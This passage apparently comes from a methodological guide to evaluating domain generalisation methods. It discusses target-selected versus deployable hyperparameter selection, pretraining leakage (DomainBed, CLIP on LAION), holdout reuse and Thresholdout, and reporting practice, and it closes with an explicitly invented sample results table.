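The optimistic baseline reuses the models from the deployable comparison, so it needs no further training. The researcher divides the labelled target examples into two parts, chooses each method's best model on the first part and measures its accuracy on the second. Every method, including ERM, gets the same number of target queries, such as DomainBed's one per configuration. Researchers should label these figures "target-selected" in the results table itself, because others may later copy them without the surrounding text.

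A target-selected result is useful mainly for judging the selection rule. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) studies rules that choose among several altered copies of an image. It says that an oracle is "not a method" but lets readers see how large a gain is relative to what was possible. One of the scores it examines captures only 4.5% of the available gain. The same calculation works for hyperparameters:

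share captured = (accuracy under the rule − average accuracy of all configurations) / (target-selected accuracy − average accuracy of all configurations).

In the normal model, this share equals the correlation between the selection score and target accuracy. A better selection rule could help if the share is low, but if the share is high and target accuracy is still poor, the training method has to improve.

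The same paper shows how hard it is to equalise tuning. It tunes two settings of its new rule but leaves the baseline at its published setting. It divides the data into five parts and chooses the settings for each part using the other four, so no image influences the settings used to score it. The paper argues that this biases the comparison against its rule. The procedure does remove the advantage of tuning and testing on the same images, but the rule's settings still come from labelled examples of the test distribution, and the baseline is not tuned on them. Tuning the baseline in the same way would be fairer.

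*HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensor data, relies mainly on source validation. It also reports results from target selection, with a warning that these are optimistic.

### Target information that enters before tuning

A researcher who chooses hyperparameters without target results can still use information about the target. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways this can happen under DomainBed's protocol. The network may have learned to recognise the target's classes in pretraining, someone may have set the search ranges after seeing target results, and researchers can choose different hyperparameters for each target.

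Most domain generalisation methods start from a network that has learned to classify ImageNet photos from their labels. Yu and colleagues trained such a network with ERM in two ways. Fine-tuning updates the whole network, while linear probing updates only the last layer and so depends more on pretraining. These are the average target accuracies:

| Dataset | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
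| PACS | 67.3% | 85.3% |
| VLCS | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| TerraIncognita | 37.6% | 48.1% |

On PACS, linear probing was slightly more accurate than fine-tuning when the target was photos (97.7% against 97.4%) but far less accurate when it was sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). On Office-Home, it was less accurate only on clip art, the style least like ImageNet by Yu and colleagues' measure. They conclude that accuracy on photo-like targets comes mostly from pretraining and not from the source domains. A method could therefore do well on such targets just by preserving the pretrained features.

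To reduce leakage, Yu and colleagues suggest training from scratch or using self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learns from images without class labels. With one self-supervised network, fine-tuning reached 57.3% on Office-Home and linear probing only 43.4%. They take this reversal as a sign of less leakage, but it is weak evidence. Features learned without labels are usually harder for a single layer to use, whatever the target, so linear probing would probably get worse even if the leakage stayed the same. Fine-tuning can also distort good pretrained features, as they mention, which could partly explain why linear probing originally did better.

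Target results can also leak through search ranges, though this is less visible. Someone who narrows the range of a penalty weight after seeing target results has already used them for part of the selection, even if the remaining search uses only source accuracy. Separate hyperparameters for each target are also unrealistic if a deployer needs one model for many unfamiliar places.

Yu and colleagues address both problems by testing each trained model on several targets. To measure the effect, they used DomainNet and NICO++, a set of photos of objects in different surroundings. They divided each dataset's six domains into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. These are the oracle gaps, in points, when the oracle had to choose one configuration for one, two or three targets:

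| Target domains | One target | Two targets | Three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photos, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The normal model predicts a fall of roughly this size. If the configurations' accuracies on different targets vary independently, averaging over K targets divides both their standard deviation and the gain from target selection by √K, which reduces the gain by 29% with two targets and 42% with three. The measured reductions were 24% to 53% with two and 35% to 79% with three. Adding targets reduces the gain less when the same configurations do well on all of them. It also leaves fewer domains for training, and the result is still target-selected.

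With four domains, as in PACS, a researcher might choose one configuration for all targets by averaging each configuration's source-validation scores over the four experiments. This would leak target labels, because the sketches that are the target in one experiment are source data in the other three.

Yu and colleagues then tested ten algorithms with self-supervised networks, using two targets per model on DomainNet and NICO++. Two of the algorithms, Fishr and SagNet, try to make the network less dependent on the domain, as CORAL does, and SWAD averages the network's weights over part of training. The table gives average accuracy over five datasets, with ranks in brackets:

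| Algorithm | Old: supervised ResNet | New: self-supervised ResNet | New: self-supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9% (1) | 69.0% (1) | 73.8% (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9% (2) | 67.8% (3) | 71.9% (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2% (3) | 65.4% (8) | 71.8% (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2% (4) | 65.2% (9) | 71.2% (9) |
| Mixup | 69.6% (5) | 66.3% (4) | 71.9% (4) |
| ERM | 69.6% (6) | 65.7% (6) | 71.8% (5) |
| RSC | 69.0% (7) | 67.9% (2) | 72.0% (2) |
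| Group DRO | 67.6% (8) | 64.9% (10) | 71.3% (8) |
| IRM | 67.5% (9) | 65.5% (7) | 71.6% (7) |
| MMD | 65.8% (10) | 65.9% (5) | 67.0% (10) |

Yu and colleagues see the changes in rank as a sign that the old protocol may rank methods wrongly. The clearest case is RSC, which trailed ERM by 0.6 points in the old results and leads it by 2.2 on the new ResNet. Many of the other changes involve tiny differences. On the transformer, the methods ranked second to ninth are within 0.8 points of one another.

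Some changes in rank have other causes. Yu and colleagues changed MMD's search range because its training loss would not fall with the old one, and MMD then rose to fifth place on the new ResNet. SagNet's ninth place on that ResNet may come from a misprint. The main table gives it 59.2% on Office-Home, but its accuracies on the four targets average 61.2%, which would put it seventh.

The old and new results also differ in budget. The new experiments tried ten configurations instead of 20, and reran the best one twice instead of repeating the search. Training on DomainNet lasted 15,000 steps, because the loss had not settled after 5,000. Leakage alone therefore can't account for the new ranking.

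As a further check, Yu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the two largest datasets. The ranking of algorithms had a correlation of 0.26 with the supervised ranking, and 0.58 and 0.60 with the two self-supervised ones. With ten algorithms, a rank correlation below about 0.65 isn't significant at the 5% level, so these results support their remedy only weakly. SWAD's first place is more convincing because it held in every setting.

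### Pretraining on images from the web

Web-scale training data make this kind of leakage much harder to rule out. CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, does unusually well on sketches and paintings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of this success comes from such images in its training data.

Researchers hand-labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a large collection of web images, as natural, ambiguous or renditions (mainly sketches, paintings and graphics), then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the 200 million images, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. An earlier study had removed the LAION images most similar to common test sets, but at least 6.4% of those it kept were renditions, so removing near-copies of test images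 still leaves images in the same style.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on images that their classifiers had also sorted:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

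Accuracy on renditions was less than half as high without renditions in training. The random sample is an imperfect comparison because it also contains many ambiguous images that the first set leaves out. The second set avoids this problem because it differs from the first only in the replaced images. On most rendition test sets, training on natural images alone gave about 0.4 times the accuracy of training on a random sample, and this ratio was stable from 4 million to 57 million images. But an accuracy of 17.8% is still far above chance with hundreds of classes, so CLIP had learned something from photos that carried over to renditions.

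The usual test sets overstate how well the model trained only on natural images handles renditions. It scored 22.0% on their renditions, but some of those images are natural photos.

If a network's training data included sketches, its accuracy on sketches doesn't show that a method can generalise from photos to sketches, though a deployer still has good reason to use that network.

### Repeated use of one benchmark

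Researchers also accumulate target information when they keep testing on the same data, because earlier scores influence what they try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with 10,000 random features and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept features whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had used the same examples to choose the features.

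Their remedy is Thresholdout, a program that keeps the holdout set hidden and answers questions about it. For each model the analyst submits, it does the following:

1. It compares the model's accuracy on the training and holdout sets.
2. If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
3. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added and reduces a budget by one.
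4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

In the simulation, this prevented overfitting to the holdout set. The proven guarantee, however, requires a great deal of data. For m queries, a budget of B, a maximum error of τ and a failure probability of β, one of the paper's two sufficient conditions comes to about

n ≥ 1536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ²

holdout examples. For 100 queries, a budget of 20, a maximum error of 5 points and a failure probability of 5%, that is about 110 million examples. Measuring 100 models fixed in advance with the same precision takes about 1,700. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their simulation worked with 10,000 holdout examples and looser settings, but then the formal guarantee doesn't apply.

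Under distribution shift, Thresholdout's budget will soon run out. If the training set comes from the old hospitals and the holdout set from a new one, the two accuracies will often differ by more than the threshold even without overfitting. Dwork and colleagues note that the estimate compared with the holdout accuracy need not come from the training set, so a small labelled sample from the new hospital could supply it. Even then, Thresholdout protects only against chance overestimates. It still reveals which models are really better at the new hospital, so a configuration chosen using it is target-selected.

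Adding more noise to the benchmark's scores would reduce the expected gain from target selection. If the true accuracies of 100 configurations have a standard deviation of 1 point and the added noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected gain falls from 2.51 points to 1.12. But the same noise would make it hard to tell whether one method is really a point better than another.

Reusing test sets has done less harm in practice than theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on newly collected versions of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. Each point of improvement on the old test sets corresponded to more than a point on the new ones, even after years of competition. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites similar evidence from Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, where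 rankings on public data predicted rankings on private data well. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes such results partly to similarity between models, which limits how much they overfit to a test set.

The oracle gap can still be large. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tuning on CIFAR-10 test data raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points compared with tuning on validation data. Models tuned either way did about equally well on a separate test set, so the gain was mostly luck. The oracle gap in DomainBed doesn't come from this kind of luck, because selection and the final test use different target images.

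### What to report

A report on a method for out-of-distribution generalisation should give the following:

- The data used at each stage, from setting the search ranges to designing the selection rule. Zaveri's rule needed no target labels when it ran, but target results had influenced its design. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) also recommends asking how often, and in what way, researchers have used a test set.
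- The search space and budget for each method, including the computing time it actually used. Without these, readers can't tell a better method from a longer search.
- The selection rule and checkpoint policy, in enough detail for someone else to apply them. A name isn't enough, because papers have used the same name for different rules.
- Deployable and target-selected results side by side. The difference shows how much of the claimed accuracy depends on target labels.
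- Repetitions of the whole procedure, from drawing configurations to the final test. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) is a good example in other respects, since it states its search grid, training length and checkpoint policy and selects only on source data. But its standard deviations come from three runs of the selected configuration, so they leave out the chance that a repeated search would select a different one.
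- The result for each target, since a single one can decide which method has the higher average.
- The worst target, and the worst group where group labels exist. A patient at the worst hospital gains nothing from a good average.
- The pretraining data, and whether they contain images like those in each target. If nobody knows, the report should say so.

### A sample results table

The table below uses invented numbers. A researcher compares ERM with a method that adds an invariance penalty, using each of four hospitals as the target in turn. For each method, the researcher starts from the same pretrained network, tries 20 configurations per target and keeps the last checkpoint of each run. The researcher repeats the whole search five times and gives standard errors in brackets.

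| Invented accuracies, in per cent | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Hospital D (worst) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, pooled source validation | 93 (0.4) | 91 (0.5) | 88 (0.6) | 72 (2.4) | 86.0 (0.6) |
| Penalty, pooled source validation | 92 (0.5) | 90 (0.6) | 87 (0.7) | 75 (3.2) | 86.0 (0.8) |
| ERM, target-selected | 94 (0.4) | 92 (0.4) | 89 (0.5) | 77 (1.5) | 88.0 (0.4) |
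| Penalty, target-selected | 93 (0.4) | 91 (0.5) | 89 (0.5) | 87 (1.2) | 90.0 (0.4) |

A paper that printed only the first and last rows would report a gain of 4 points. When both methods use source validation, the average gain is zero. The penalty's 3-point lead at hospital D has a standard error of 4 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

When hyperparameters for both methods are chosen using target results, the penalty leads by 2 points on average, entirely because it is 10 points better at hospital D. The search therefore produced models that work better at hospital D, but source validation usually failed to pick them. The researcher could reasonably look for a better selection rule and test it on other hospitals, but could not claim that the method improves accuracy in deployment.

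Suppose also that the average configuration scores 84% with ERM and 82% with the penalty. Source validation then captures half of the available gain for each method, 2 of 4 points for ERM and 4 of 8 for the penalty. It works equally well for both, but the penalty method depends on it more.

### Costs and the case for a fixed protocol

The sample table would take 2 × 4 × 20 × 5 = 800 training runs. Adding the target-selected rows and reporting each target separately take more space but no more runs, because they use the same models. Most of the runs come from the five repetitions, since a single search would need only 160. Yu and colleagues saved computation by training 12 models per algorithm and target instead of DomainBed's 60, but they gave up repeated searches.

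To save compute, it is probably better to try fewer configurations than to run only one search. In the normal model with a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5, going from 20 configurations to ten lowers each method's expected accuracy by about 0.3 points. The drop is the same for both methods if their configurations vary equally. With a single search, readers can't tell how much luck affected the result.

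A fixed protocol, such as DomainBed's, makes many of these decisions for researchers. It prevents them from picking the selection rule that favours their own method, makes results from different papers easier to compare, and lets researchers share one carefully tuned ERM baseline. The shared rule should still be one that works without target labels, because using those labels can change the ranking even when every method has access to them, as happened on TerraIncognita.

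A fixed protocol can also contain a mistake. MMD did badly in the old results partly because its search range was unsuitable, and a shared selection rule may contradict a particular method's assumption. Yu and colleagues use source validation for their new rankings but doubt that it is the best rule.

A sensible compromise would be to fix the datasets, network, budget and one deployable selection rule for everyone. Researchers could then add results under their own rule if they chose it before seeing any target results. The shared rule would make papers comparable, and the added results would show how the method performs when used as its designers intended. Researchers would still adapt their methods to the shared datasets over time, so the benchmark would need new target domains every few years.
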